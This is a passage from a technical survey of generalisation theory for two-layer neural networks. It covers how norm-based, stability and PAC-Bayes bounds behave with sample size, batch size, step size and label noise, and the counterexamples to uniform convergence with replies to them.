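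These exponents come from fits over a limited range of sample sizes on MNIST, so they may not hold elsewhere. They also do not show how the initialisation-based path norm κ₀ grows with n. Lei and Xie kept the examples and labels fixed in their experiments.

### Why more data can require larger weights

A linear model shows how norms can grow with n. If the n inputs are perpendicular vectors of length 1, each example needs its own component in the weight vector w. The smallest w that gives every example a margin of γ is γ Σ y_i x_i, whose length is γ√n. This is the case a = 0.5, in which the bound for linear functions does not fall as n grows. If the examples share a direction that predicts the label, one component of w can contribute to the margins of many examples, and the norm can grow more slowly.

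Whether a norm grows with the number of examples, n, also depends on which norm is measured. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Closed-form ℓ_r norm scaling with data for overparameterized linear regression*, study linear models with more weights than examples and independent Gaussian inputs. Among all weight vectors that fit the data exactly, they take the one with the smallest p-norm and measure its r-norm, which is the r-th root of the sum of the absolute weights, each raised to the power r. With enough data, r-norms with r above 2(p − 1) level off, while those with smaller r grow as n^(1/r − 1/(2(p − 1))). For p = 1.9, for example, the 1-norm would grow as n^0.44.

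In Zhang and Louis's simulations with 50,000 weights, only one of which was relevant, the transition for p = 1.5 came at about 1,400 examples. For p = 1.9 it did not appear, and all the norms kept growing at roughly √n. They found the same pattern in diagonal linear networks, which are linear models that represent each weight through products of trainable parameters, with the scale of the starting weights determining the effective value of p. On the same data, one norm-based bound can therefore fall while another stays flat, depending on the norm and the scale of the starting weights.

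Earlier work on kernel methods found that label noise can contribute to norm growth, but Nagarajan and Kolter observed strong growth without adding any noise to the MNIST labels.

Another approach is to cap the weights during training. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, consider two-layer networks in which every weight lies between −1 and 1. They suppose that some capped network with m₀ hidden units classifies all data from the source correctly with a margin of at least c. If a ReLU network with m > m₀ units has the lowest possible cross-entropy loss under the cap, its error rate on new data is at most of order

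m₀/(cm) + d(m₀ + c)√(log(4d))/(c√n) + √(log(2/δ)/n).

This expression has no hidden dependence on n because m₀ and c are set by the data source, not by the trained network. Combining m/m₀ copies of the smaller network multiplies its margin by m/m₀ without breaking the cap, so the margin can grow in proportion to the width. The largest path norm that the cap allows also grows in proportion to the width, so their ratio stays bounded.

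The bound has the right dependence on n but can be very large. With d = 784, m₀ = 10, c = 1 and 60,000 examples, its second term is about 100 before constants. The result also applies only when training comes close to the lowest loss possible under the cap. Ordinary stochastic gradient descent imposes no cap, so the result does not explain the norms measured on MNIST.

### Batch size and step size

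In Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments, increasing the batch size while keeping the number of examples fixed at 16,384 lowered the bounds by a factor of about 100, although test error rose slightly. Networks trained with smaller batches ended up farther from their initialisation.

They suggest that noise in the updates may be the cause, and a rough calculation supports this. With batches of b examples, the noise in each step is proportional to 1/√b, and E epochs take En/b steps. If the noise in different steps is independent, the distance it produces grows as the square root of the number of steps, so for a fixed step size the total is proportional to √(En)/b. Raising the batch size from 1 to 32 would make this part of the distance 32 times smaller. For a fixed batch size and number of epochs, it would grow as √n, which again gives a = 0.5. Real training differs from this calculation because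 the noise shrinks as the network fits its examples and the number of epochs varies.

Some PAC-Bayes bounds have the same problem as Rademacher bounds. *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds* (2026) compares two PAC-Bayes bounds at step sizes of 0.01 and 0.05. Test error was nearly constant as the batch size changed, but the bounds varied noticeably. Most of the fall in the paper's own bound occurred between batch sizes of 200 and 500. As the hidden width K increased, the paper's bound grew as K^0.27 in one training setting and K^0.38 in the other, although test error fell slightly in both.

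### Random labels

A bound should also rise as more of the training labels become random. *Generalization Bound of Gradient Flow through Training Trajectory and Data-dependent Kernel* (2025) tests this on two-layer networks with 400 hidden units and the softplus activation, a smooth version of the ReLU. The networks learn to tell cats from dogs in 4,000 CIFAR-10 images. As the share of random labels increased, the main term of the paper's bound rose and closely followed the measured generalisation gap. This term depends on the size of the loss gradients throughout training, and noisy labels keep those gradients large. The result therefore supports a bound based on the training path, but does not directly test bounds that use only the final weights.

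Random labels also show why a useful bound has to restrict the class of networks. Two-layer networks with unrestricted weights can fit random labels, as in the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, so the Rademacher complexity of the class is close to its maximum. A bound that uses this complexity is practically vacuous for every network in the class, including those trained on true labels.

Limits on the weights can separate the two cases. Suppose that ReLU networks with path norm at most κ can fit nearly every assignment of random signs with a margin of at least γ. The best correlation with the signs is then nearly always at least γ, so the Rademacher complexity is at least about γ. For inputs of length 1, the complexity is also at most 2κ/√n. Together these give, approximately,

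κ/γ ≥ √n/2.

For 50,000 examples with coin-flip labels, the ratio κ/γ must be at least about 112, so the complexity term of the margin bound, 4κ/(γ√n), is at least 2. The bound is therefore vacuous, as it should be for random labels, but the bound may still be small for true labels if they need a lower ratio.

The inequality also implies that, with random labels, a must be at least 0.5 as the sample size becomes large. In the two-layer MNIST experiment, the exponent was about 0.43 with true labels. Networks trained on real digits therefore look similar to networks that memorise noise if we compare only how their norms grow with the sample size.

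The same argument covers partly random labels. If a share ρ of the labels is random, applying the inequality to those examples alone gives κ/γ ≥ √(ρn)/2 and a complexity term of at least 2√ρ, or about 0.63 for ρ = 0.1. A network that fits every training label and otherwise predicts perfectly would have a gap of only about 0.05 on test data with the same noise, because half of the random labels are right by chance. The bound correctly rises with label noise, but here it is at least twelve times too large.

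In their earlier study, Nagarajan and Kolter found an effect in the same direction for networks with four hidden layers. The distance from initialisation grew faster with n when more of the labels were random.

Neyshabur and colleagues divided the margins of two-layer networks by their complexity measure, so that a network could not gain an advantage simply by scaling up its outputs. They report that the distributions of these normalised margins under true and random labels matched the difference in generalisation, though they show this only in a plot. This is useful evidence that the measure responds to the labels and not just to the architecture, but the test is easy to pass because fitting random labels requires a high ratio of norm to margin in any case.

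### Correlations across many training settings

Some studies test many complexity measures at once by training many networks with different settings and checking whether each measure ranks them by their generalisation gaps. The best known is a 2019 study of deep convolutional networks by Jiang and colleagues, which *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) also cites for its negative correlations. Because a good average correlation can hide conditions in which a measure fails, a 2020 study by Dziugaite and colleagues, also on deep convolutional networks, tested how well such relationships hold when the training conditions change.

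These results may not carry over to two-layer networks, because many norm-based bounds for deep networks multiply norms across layers, so small changes in each layer can change the product a lot. But the experiments above show that the sign of a correlation can depend on which setting changes. The distance from initialisation and test error both fell as two-layer networks got wider, so their correlation was positive. In the deeper networks, the bounds fell but test error rose slightly as the batch size increased, which gives a negative correlation. A collection that mixes both kinds of change could produce a correlation of either sign, depending on how many networks of each kind it contains.

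## What theory says about the complexity gradient descent reaches

Norm-based bounds require measuring the norm after training, unless a theorem about training bounds it in advance. If gradient descent provably stays within some distance of its starting weights, the complexity of the set of all networks within that distance bounds the generalisation gap.

### Distance travelled in lazy training

The easiest case to analyse is lazy training, in which the weights move so little that the network behaves like a fixed kernel method. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks*, Arora, Du and colleagues (2019) studied this case for ReLU networks trained with squared error. The output weights are fixed at 1/√m or −1/√m, and gradient descent changes only the hidden weights, which start as independent Gaussians with a small variance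 s². Every input has length 1, and every label lies between −1 and 1.

In a very wide network each unit moves only a tiny distance, so few units switch between active and inactive on any training input. The output on x_i is then nearly linear in the change W − W0. Its slope is a vector z_i of md numbers, which contains v_j x_i for each unit j that is active on x_i at the start and zeros for the other units. As the width grows, the inner products z_i·z_j converge to the entries of a kernel matrix H:

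H_ij = (x_i·x_j)(π − arccos(x_i·x_j))/(2π).

The diagonal entries are 1/2, because about half the units are active on any input.

With a small s the starting outputs are close to zero, so training has to find a change whose inner product with each z_i equals y_i. Many changes do this. Gradient descent only ever adds combinations of the z_i, which leads it to the shortest one, Σ c_i z_i with c = H⁻¹y. The squared length of this change is cᵀHc, and therefore

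‖W − W0‖_F ≈ √(yᵀH⁻¹y).

The networks within distance B of W0 are approximately linear functions of the z_i, whose squared length is 1/2. By the bound for linear functions, their Rademacher complexity is at most about B/√(2n). The bound on the gap doubles this, and the training loss is zero. Take any loss between 0 and 1 that is zero at the correct label and changes no faster than the output. The population loss is then at most about

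√(2yᵀH⁻¹y/n).

The full theorem adds a smaller term of order √(ln(n/(λ₀δ))/n), where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of H and δ is the failure probability. The width does not appear in the bound, but the proof needs a very wide network. The convergence theorem on which Arora and colleagues build already requires a width of order n⁶, which for 10,000 examples is 10²⁴ hidden units before other factors.

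The same matrix determines how fast training proceeds. Let e_i be the eigenvectors of H, with eigenvalues λ_i. After k steps of size η, the error along e_i has shrunk to (1 − ηλ_i)^k of its initial value. The bound depends on the same eigenvectors and eigenvalues, because yᵀH⁻¹y = Σ (e_i·y)²/λ_i. Labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are therefore quick to fit and require little movement of the weights.

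If y_i = α(β·x_i)^p, where p is 1 or an even number, Arora and colleagues prove that the distance √(yᵀH⁻¹y) is at most 3p|α|‖β‖^p, which does not depend on n. The generalisation bound then falls as 1/√n. For a linear function with ‖β‖ = 1 and 10,000 examples, the bound is 0.042. If the inputs are spread evenly over 1,024 dimensions, a network that always outputs zero has a lower average absolute error than this, 0.025, because the labels have a typical size of only 1/32.

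### The test on true and random labels

Arora and colleagues computed the formula for the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training images from each data set, and trained networks with 10,000 hidden units. They then replaced a growing share of the labels with random ones. The formula's value rose almost in line with the test error. The true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors of H, while the random labels were spread nearly evenly over all of them, which explains why networks take longer to fit random labels.

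This is a more demanding test than measuring norms after training, because the formula uses only the training inputs and labels. But the theorem requires a width far greater than 10,000, so the agreement supports the formula without confirming the theorem.

The bound is also large when labels are noisy. For coin-flip labels, the average value of yᵀH⁻¹y is the sum of the diagonal entries of H⁻¹. Each of these entries is at least 2 because the diagonal entries of H are 1/2. The bound is therefore typically at least 2. If a share ρ of the labels is random, the same calculation gives at least 2√(ρ(2 − ρ)). For ρ = 0.1 this is 0.87, although the error rate could be as low as 0.05. The bound exceeds 0.5 once about 3% of the labels are random.

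### Logistic loss and narrower networks

The analysis of fitting every label exactly depends on the smallest eigenvalue of H, which is one reason for the enormous width. But classification only requires outputs with the right sign. For the logistic loss, ln(1 + exp(−y f(x))), the two-class form of cross-entropy, a short argument shows that the distance stays small.

Suppose the units start in pairs that cancel, so that the starting outputs are zero. Suppose also that the vectors z_i are separable with a margin γ_H, meaning that some change Ū of length 1 satisfies y_i(Ū·z_i) ≥ γ_H for every training example. Compare T steps of gradient descent, each of size 1, with the reference weights U = W0 + (ln T/γ_H)Ū. The margins at U are at least ln T, so its training loss is at most 1/T. In the linear approximation the loss is convex, and the usual analysis of gradient descent on convex functions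 gives

‖W_T − U‖² ≤ ‖W0 − U‖² + 2T L_S(U) ≤ (ln T/γ_H)² + 2.

The distance from W0 is then at most 2 ln T/γ_H + √2, which grows only logarithmically with the training time T. The complexity bound is therefore of order ln T/(γ_H√n). The training loss falls to order (ln T)²/(γ_H² T). If γ_H does not shrink as n grows, about n steps are enough to reduce the guaranteed error to order 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors.

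A much narrower network now suffices. If s = 1 and the total distance is R, at most R²/a² units can move farther than a, and about 0.8am units start within a of switching on or off for a given input. If a is chosen to make these two numbers roughly equal, about (Rm)^(2/3) units might switch. They change the output by at most order R^(4/3)/m^(1/6), which stays bounded if m is of order R⁸. Since R is about ln n/γ_H, the width has to grow only as a power of ln n, but it still depends heavily on the margin. With γ_H = 0.1, the factor γ_H⁻⁸ is 10⁸.

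This result depends mostly on the separability condition. For coin-flip labels, γ_H is at most about 1/√(2n), because a linear class with weights of length 1 cannot correlate better than that with random signs. The complexity bound is then above 1, as it should be for labels that no network can predict better than chance.

### Stability and the 1/n rate

Another line of work uses algorithmic stability instead of a function class. *Stability and Generalization Analysis of Gradient Methods for Shallow Neural Networks* (2022) describes stability in terms of how changes to the training examples affect the learning algorithm's output. If changing any one example barely changes the output, the algorithm cannot have memorised that example.

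The logistic setting above shows how this can give a faster rate. Run gradient descent once on all n examples and once with example i left out. For a smooth convex loss, a small enough gradient step never pushes two sets of weights apart. Only the gradient of example i can separate the two runs, and at each step it adds at most 1/n times the current loss on that example. Adding up the steps and averaging over i gives

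average distance between the runs ≤ (1/n) Σ_t L_S(W_t) ≤ [(ln T)²/(2γ_H²) + 2]/n.

Example i is new to the run that left it out, and the loss changes by no more than the weights do. So after training on n − 1 examples, the expected loss on new data exceeds the expected training loss by at most this amount. With T = n, the training loss and the gap are both of order (ln n)²/(γ_H² n). For 10,000 examples, 10,000 steps and γ_H = 0.2, the gap is at most about 0.11, while the main term of the complexity bound is about 1.3.

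The ball containing the trained network still has complexity of order R/√n, consistent with the lower bounds. The stability argument gives a tighter bound because it applies only to the path gradient descent takes, and the losses along that path are small.

Label noise removes the advantage. If the reference weights U have a training loss of ε and lie at distance R from W0, the sum of the losses grows like Tε, and longer training weakens the guarantee. Stopping at the best time gives an expected loss of about

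ε + R√(2ε/n) + R²/(2n).

The 1/n rate holds only when ε is close to zero. For a fixed positive ε, the middle term returns the rate to 1/√n. Class-level fast rates for squared error arise differently, from the curvature of the loss. Arora and colleagues make the related criticism that stability bounds using only general properties of the optimiser become vacuous after many epochs.

The derivation also relies on convexity, which a finite network lacks. The 2022 paper describes analyses without the kernel approximation, such as *Stability & Generalisation of Gradient Descent for Shallow Neural Networks without the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2021), as the work most closely related to its own. It also notes that most stability analyses bound only the expected gap, although uniform stability, a stricter notion, can give bounds that hold with high probability.

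### Complexity as a slow variable

In lazy training, the hidden units barely change their initial features. *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks* (Montanari and Urbani, 2025) analyses training in which the features can change, and tracks the network's complexity over time.

Every hidden weight vector in the model has length 1 throughout training, and the output weights are v_j = a_j/m. The path norm κ is therefore the average of the |a_j|, which all start equal. The inputs are standard Gaussian vectors, with lengths of about √d. In the main case, each label is y = g(u·x) + ε, where u is a single hidden direction and ε is noise with standard deviation τ. Training follows gradient flow on the squared error, which is the limit of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

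The numbers of examples and input dimensions go to infinity together, and then the width does too, with a fixed ratio α = n/(md) of examples to hidden weights. Since ‖X‖_F is about √(nd), the path-norm bound becomes

G_S(F) ≤ 2κ√(d/n) = 2κ/√(αm).

Interpolating pure noise of standard deviation τ requires a complexity of at least about τ, by the same argument as for random labels, so the path norm must grow to order √m before the network can interpolate the noise. Montanari and Urbani use a bound of this form, which they credit to Bartlett, and ask when the path norm reaches that size under gradient flow.

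They use dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered materials. It replaces the full set of weights with a few averages that stop being random in the high-dimensional limit. In this case the averages include the inner products of a unit's weights at two different times and of two units' weights, the projection of the weights onto u, and the path norm. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) divides such averages into correlation functions, which describe how activity at two times varies together, and response functions, which describe how a small disturbance at one time affects a later one. The averages satisfy a closed set of equations that depend on all their earlier values.

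For each training example, the fitting error y_i − f(x_i) is a random function of the weights. To make the equations manageable, Montanari and Urbani replace it with a Gaussian random function that has the same mean and covariance. This preserves how similar the errors of any two networks are on average, but discards finer dependence. The theory is therefore exact for the Gaussian version but approximate for real networks. They solve the equations numerically at increasing widths and use perturbation theory for the infinite-width limit.

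When a network is trained on pure noise with its path norm held at c√m, gradient flow reaches zero training error if c is above a threshold c*, which depends on α, and gets stuck at a positive error if c is below it. When the output weights can also change, a network that starts above the threshold interpolates quickly and its path norm hardly moves. A network that starts below the threshold interpolates only after its path norm has grown to about c*√m, which takes a time of order m.

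Training is therefore biased towards low complexity only if it starts with low complexity. The path norm grows so slowly that the hidden weights have time to adjust to each of its values. At any moment, the training error is close to the error it would reach if the path norm were held fixed. Whether the two errors become exactly equal in the limit is an open problem.

**Training on data with a hidden direction.** The outcome again depends on the starting path norm.

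| Starting path norm | Time | Change in the network | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 1 | Order 1 | Hidden weights align with u | Training and test error fall together |
| Order 1 | Between 1 and m | Path norm grows but stays well below √m | Gap grows but stays small |
| Order 1 | Order m and later | Path norm reaches order √m and alignment with u fades | Training error goes to zero and test error rises |
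| Order √m | Order 1/m | Hidden weights barely move | Both errors fall to about those of a linear fit |
| Order √m | Order 1 | Hidden weights move perpendicular to u | Training error falls and test error stays constant |
| Order √m, below the threshold | Order m | Path norm grows to the threshold | Training error goes to zero and test error rises |

When the initial weights are small, the network learns the useful direction long before it can memorise noise. When they are large, the network skips much or all of the feature learning because it can reduce its training error without it.

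Late in training, the test error can rise to roughly three times its lowest possible value. In one of the paper's examples, α = 0.3, τ = 0.3 and the target function matches the activation. The first phase brings the test error (half the mean squared error) down towards its minimum of τ²/2 = 0.045. After interpolation, the error is between about 0.13 and 0.15, according to the paper's formulas. Stopping early, at the end of the first phase, gives the best result.

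Montanari and Urbani compare the theory with stochastic gradient descent on two-layer networks. For pure noise, the predicted path norms and training errors agree well with the simulations, despite the Gaussian approximation and the finite steps. When they plot κ/√m against t/m, the curves for different widths nearly coincide, as expected if the time scale is of order m. They also simulated the hidden-direction example, with 200 input dimensions.

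They prove part of the picture without the approximation. If the activation is bounded and Lipschitz, no |a_j| exceeds a₀ + a₁t, where a₀ limits the starting values and a₁ does not depend on the width. Putting this limit into a complexity bound gives, with high probability,

generalisation gap ≤ C(a₀ + a₁t)²/√m.

The gap is therefore small when t is much less than m^(1/4). For 10,000 hidden units, m^(1/4) is 10, but in the approximate theory, overfitting occurs at times of order 10,000. The theorem does not cover ReLU units.

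In this model, uniform bounds based on the path norm have the right scaling. They are small while the path norm is well below √m and reach order 1 when the actual generalisation gap does. The conclusion that wider networks start to overfit later also depends on Montanari and Urbani's limit, in which the number of examples grows in proportion to the width. The width experiments on real images kept the number of examples fixed.

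### Losing features without overfitting

The alignment with u can also fade when no example is used twice, so the fading need not result from memorising noise. *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning* (Imai, Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) studies a similar network trained on a fresh batch at every step. In the limit of infinite width, two equations describe the training, one for the alignment r between the hidden weights and u, and one for the path norm κ. The alignment changes quickly until it reaches a curve on which it would stay constant if κ were fixed. Both quantities then drift slowly along this curve.

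The direction of the drift depends on the target and the activation. Expanding the equations for small r shows that κ changes at a rate of about −2qr², where q is the product of the quadratic coefficients of the target and the activation. If the two coefficients have opposite signs, κ grows and the alignment fades. Imai and colleagues find that a stronger leading nonlinear term in the target promotes this unlearning and larger starting output weights reduce it.

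The same equations imply that the population loss never rises, even as the alignment disappears. The network replaces a few well-aligned features with many weakly aligned ones and larger output weights. Fading alignment is therefore not enough to cause the rise in test error that Montanari and Urbani find, which must come from reusing noisy examples.

### How the step size limits a path norm

Gradient flow takes infinitely small steps, but real training takes finite ones, and their size limits the solutions that gradient descent can settle on. Near a minimum, each step of size η multiplies the displacement in a direction where the training loss has curvature λ by 1 − ηλ. If λ is above 2/η, the displacement grows and gradient descent moves away from the minimum. The minima where it can stay, called stable minima, therefore have a largest curvature of at most 2/η.

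Qiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Minima Cannot Overfit in Univariate ReLU Networks*, turn this into a limit on complexity for networks with a single input and a bias in each hidden unit, φ(w_j x − b_j). The output of such a network is a chain of straight lines. Each unit adds a kink where its input crosses zero, and the slope changes there by |v_j w_j|. If no two kinks coincide, the sizes of the kinks add up to the path norm. For every stable minimum,

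Σ_j |v_j w_j| g(b_j/w_j) ≤ 1/η − 1/2 + x_max√(2L_S),

where L_S is half the mean squared training error and x_max is the largest input size, or 1 if that is larger. The weight g is large for kinks in the middle of the data and falls towards zero at the edges. Without the loss term, the limit is 2 for η = 0.4 and 99.5 for η = 0.01.

The proof splits the curvature matrix into two terms. The first depends only on how the outputs respond to the weights, and its largest eigenvalue is at least 1 plus twice the weighted path norm. The second multiplies the fitting errors by the network's second derivatives, and contributes at most 2x_max√(2L_S) in absolute value. The largest eigenvalue of the whole matrix is at most 2/η, so the limit on the path norm follows. For noisy labels, Qiao and colleagues get a sharper version by bounding part of the second term with the Gaussian complexity of the second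 derivatives.

Stable minima cannot memorise noise in this setting. If the inputs are evenly spaced and the labels are pure noise with standard deviation σ, any function that interpolates them has a weighted kink total of order σn². Gradient descent could converge to such a function only with a step size of order 1/n² or smaller. Away from the edges of the data, Qiao and colleagues bound the generalisation gap by order n^(−2/5), ignoring logarithms. The squared error against the true function falls as n^(−4/5), which is the best possible rate, and no kernel method achieves it.

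The second result requires that the training loss be at or below that of the true function, that the weights stay bounded, and that the true function itself have limited kinks. Qiao and colleagues confirmed the loss condition in their experiments, but they do not prove that gradient descent reaches such a solution. A step size that is too large can also make training diverge or rule out every function close to the true one.

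Two papers from 2023 extend the idea to several inputs. *The Implicit Regularization of Dynamical Stability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* uses the ordinary path norm to bound the generalisation gap of ReLU networks without biases, at any width. At the same step size, its guarantee is better for stochastic gradient descent than for full gradient descent. *The Implicit Bias of Minima Stability in Multivariate Shallow ReLU Networks* shows that stable two-layer networks cannot approximate a certain function well unless the step size shrinks to zero, although a stable network with two hidden layers can represent it.

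### Why the limit weakens in high dimension

The weight g constrains units near the edge of the data less as the input dimension grows. *Stable Minima of ReLU Neural Networks Suffer from the Curse of Dimensionality* (Liang, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) considers inputs spread evenly over a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. For a unit whose boundary lies at distance t from the centre, g is of order (1 − t)^(d+2). At t = 0.9 this is 10⁻³ in one dimension and 10⁻¹² in ten. Such a unit is active on so few examples that it adds almost nothing to the curvature, even if its weights are large.

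A high-dimensional ball has room for exponentially many of these units, each cutting off its own small cap near the surface. Liang and colleagues use these units to prove that the worst gap among stable minima can be of order n^(−2/(d+1)), and that no other way of estimating the population loss from the data does better. Their upper bound is of order n^(−1/(2d+2)). In ten dimensions, 100 times as much data reduces the upper bound by a factor of only 1.2 and the lower bound by a factor of 2.3. Weight decay encourages a small ordinary path norm, and a limit on that norm gives a rate that does not worsen with dimension.

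Gradient descent finds such solutions in practice. Liang and colleagues trained networks with 2,048 hidden units on 512 noisy examples of a linear function in ten dimensions. With a step size of 0.9, every unit was active on at most about 10% of the data, and the squared error was 1.105, close to the noise variance of 1. With a step size of 0.01 and weight decay, the error was 0.055. In further experiments with one to five input dimensions, the error of plain gradient descent fell more slowly with the number of examples n in higher dimensions, at only about n^(−0.1) in five dimensions. With weight decay, the error fell faster than n^(−0.5) in every dimension tested.

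How the inputs are arranged matters as much as how many dimensions they have. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* proves that if the data lie on a few q-dimensional balls inside a larger space, the rate is n^(−1/(2q+4)), apart from a term of order 1/√n, so the exponent depends on q rather than on the dimension of the larger space.

Inputs on the surface of a sphere are the worst case. A hyperplane can separate any one input from all the others, so a network with n hidden units can give each of the n examples its own unit and fit any labels. Each unit is active on only one example, and the largest curvature is at most 1 + (D² + 2)/n, where D is the largest label size. Such a network is stable at step sizes up to almost 2. Experimenters often scale inputs to length 1, which puts them on a sphere. If the hidden units have biases, the step size alone then doesn't guarantee generalisation.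 Without biases, and with inputs spread evenly over the sphere, the generalisation gap is again at most of order n^(−1/4), ignoring logarithmic factors.

In an experiment with 50 input dimensions and a noise variance of 1, the same training procedure gave a squared error of 1.02 for inputs on a sphere and 0.07 for inputs on 20 lines. Real images seem to lie between these extremes. With 30,000 examples labelled by the same underlying function, gradient descent quickly interpolated the labels of Gaussian inputs, but showed little overfitting on MNIST digits for tens of thousands of steps.

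## Solvable models and constructed cases where uniform bounds succeed or fail

When a bound is far above the generalisation gap measured on real images, the cause may be a weak proof, a badly chosen function class or a limit of uniform convergence itself. Theorists can distinguish these causes in artificial problems, where they can calculate the true gap and sometimes the best possible uniform bound.

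### A linear classifier with a tiny gap and no useful uniform bound

Nagarajan and Kolter begin by applying uniform convergence to the smallest possible class of functions. They choose a collection 𝒮 of training samples with total probability at least 1 − δ, and let F contain only the functions that training produces on samples in 𝒮. The uniform bound is then the largest value of |L(f) − L_S(f)| over all f in F and all S in 𝒮, including pairs where f comes from training on a sample other than S. The tightest such bound uses the 𝒮 that minimises this value.

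In their linear example, each input has a few signal coordinates and D noise coordinates. The signal part is 2yu, where y is the label and u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise part z is Gaussian with variance 32/D in each coordinate, so its squared length is about 32. The classifier starts at zero and takes one gradient step of size 1 for each example, which gives signal weights 2nu and noise weights Σ y_i z_i. Its margin on training example i is

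y_i f(x_i) = 4 + ‖z_i‖² + Σ_{j≠i} y_i y_j z_i·z_j.

The last term has a typical size of 32√(n/D), which is about 1 when n = 1,000 and D = 1,000,000. The margins are then:

| Input | From the signal | From the input's own noise | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training input | 4 | 32 | about 36 |
| New input | 4 | none | about 4 |
| Training input with its noise reversed | 4 | −32 | about −28 |

The classifier makes no training errors and gets only about 4 in 100,000 new inputs wrong. But reversing the noise part of every input in the training sample S, while keeping the signal and the label, produces a new sample S′ on which the classifier gets every example wrong.

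Gaussian noise is symmetric, so S′ has the same distribution as S. Four conditions each fail with probability at most δ: S is in 𝒮, S′ is in 𝒮, the classifier trained on S has a low error rate on new data, and that classifier gets all of S′ wrong. For δ below 1/4, some sample therefore satisfies all four. The classifier trained on that sample belongs to F and has a population loss near 0 but a loss of 1 on S′, so the uniform bound must be close to 1.

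Choosing 𝒮 more carefully does not help, because each classifier has its own bad sample. Nearly every sample is bad for some classifier, so excluding all the bad samples from 𝒮 would exclude most of the probability.

The norm-based bound fails here because the weights grow with the sample size n. Their length is about 6√n and the inputs have length about 5.7, so the bound on the linear class's complexity is about 34. With γ = 36, the complexity term is 2 · 34/36 ≈ 1.9 at every sample size. Nagarajan and Kolter's theorem shows that no better description of the trained weights could reduce a two-sided uniform bound to a useful size.

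The result is restricted to two-sided bounds because the classifier does worse on S′ than on new data, which an upper bound on L(f) − L_S(f) alone does not rule out. However, the symmetrisation argument limits the gap in both directions by 2R_n(H), so the result also applies to Rademacher bounds. Nagarajan and Kolter show that it applies to the existing ways of turning PAC-Bayes bounds into guarantees for a single network as well.

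### Two concentric spheres

The same strategy works on a two-layer ReLU network trained in the ordinary way. Nagarajan and Kolter drew inputs uniformly from two 1,000-dimensional spheres of radius 1 and 1.1, and labelled each input by its sphere. They trained networks with 100,000 hidden units on between 4,096 and 65,536 examples, until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell as n^(−0.5), the rate a well-behaved bound would give.

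To build S′, they moved every training point straight in or out to the other sphere and changed its label to match. The network misclassified all of S′. Since the inputs are uniform on both spheres and the classes are equally common, S′ again has the same distribution as S. As before, the network has a low error rate on new data but an error rate of 1 on S′, a typical sample, so any two-sided uniform bound that holds for both S and S′ is close to 1.

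Plots of the decision boundary show that, near a training point, it bends away from that point and past the other sphere, so the nearest point on the other sphere is on the wrong side. Near a new point, the boundary usually runs between the spheres. The bends cover too little of the space to affect test error.

Ordinary adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to cause mistakes, would not be enough for this argument. A sample made of them is not a typical draw from the data source, so 𝒮 could exclude it without any loss.

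For the spheres, Nagarajan and Kolter observed the misclassification of S′ but did not prove it. They do have a proof for an infinitely wide two-layer network with exponential activations and a frozen first layer. After one gradient step per example, this network computes

f(x) = Σ_i y_i exp(‖(x + x_i)/2‖²).

Each input has a signal part yu with squared length D/4 and a noise part with squared length about D. For a new input, training examples of the same class contribute about exp(0.75D) each and the others about exp(0.5D), so the network classifies it correctly once D is large compared with ln n. If we reverse the signal and label of a training input but keep its noise, the network misclassifies the result, because the original example contributes about exp(D) with the old label and outweighs all the others. The number of noise dimensions has to grow only as ln n here, whereas the linear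 example needs more noise dimensions than training examples.

### How much the spheres depend on the set-up

The spheres result depends on the experimental settings. Nagarajan and Kolter report that with an outer radius of 2 instead of 1.1, the network classified both the test data and S′ perfectly. The effect also weakens if n is too large for the network's width and input dimension. Their results do not rule out uniform convergence for training with weight decay. Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), repeats this caveat.

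Bachmann, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Hofmann (2021), in *Uniform Convergence, Adversarial Spheres and a Simple Remedy*, traced the effect to the ReLU's scaling property. They studied lazy training in infinitely wide networks with a bias, or added constant, only at the output. Their formulas imply that the trained network has the form

f(x) = c + ‖x‖ g(x/‖x‖).

The function g depends only on the direction of x. The constant c depends on the training set and grows in magnitude with the variance of the initial output bias.

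Suppose the inner sphere has label +1, the outer one has label −1, and the network fits these values exactly on the training set. Moving an inner training point to radius 1.1 changes its output from 1 to c + 1.1(1 − c) = 1.1 − 0.1c. The correct output there is negative, which requires c to be above 11. Similarly, an outer training point moved to the inner sphere is classified correctly only if c is above 10. The network therefore gets all of S′ wrong when c is below 10 and all of it right when c is above 11.

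With an outer radius of 2, the two thresholds fall to 1 and 2, which fits Nagarajan and Kolter's observation that the effect disappears. Bachmann and colleagues show that a larger output bias or a sample above a critical size also removes the effect. They conclude that the failure comes from this data set and from the network relying more on direction than on length, and they question whether the failure is relevant to realistic data.

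The theorems still hold, including the linear one, which involves no ReLU. But that conclusion weakens the case that the bounds are large on real images for the same reason. Nobody has an equivalent of S′ for MNIST, where reversing the "noise" in an image has no obvious meaning.

### Bounding a nearby predictor instead

Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, accept that uniform convergence fails for the trained predictor f and apply it to a different one. Their surrogate Q is a predictor that stays close to f but depends less on the training sample. The expected gap splits exactly into three parts:

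E[L(f) − L_S(f)] = E[L(f) − L(Q)] + E[L(Q) − L_S(Q)] + E[L_S(Q) − L_S(f)].

Uniform convergence has to control only the middle part. The other two compare f with Q, on new data and on the training data.

In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, a natural surrogate sets the noise weights to zero. The signal weights are 2nu for every sample, so the surrogate class contains a single function, which makes no errors and has zero gap. The whole difference between f and Q is then the error rate of 4 in 100,000. Nagarajan and Kolter considered this simplified classifier but objected that a bound for it would not fully explain why the original one generalises. The decomposition meets this objection only if we can show directly that the noise weights cause few errors on new data, which is easy here because the noise is Gaussian and independent of everything else.

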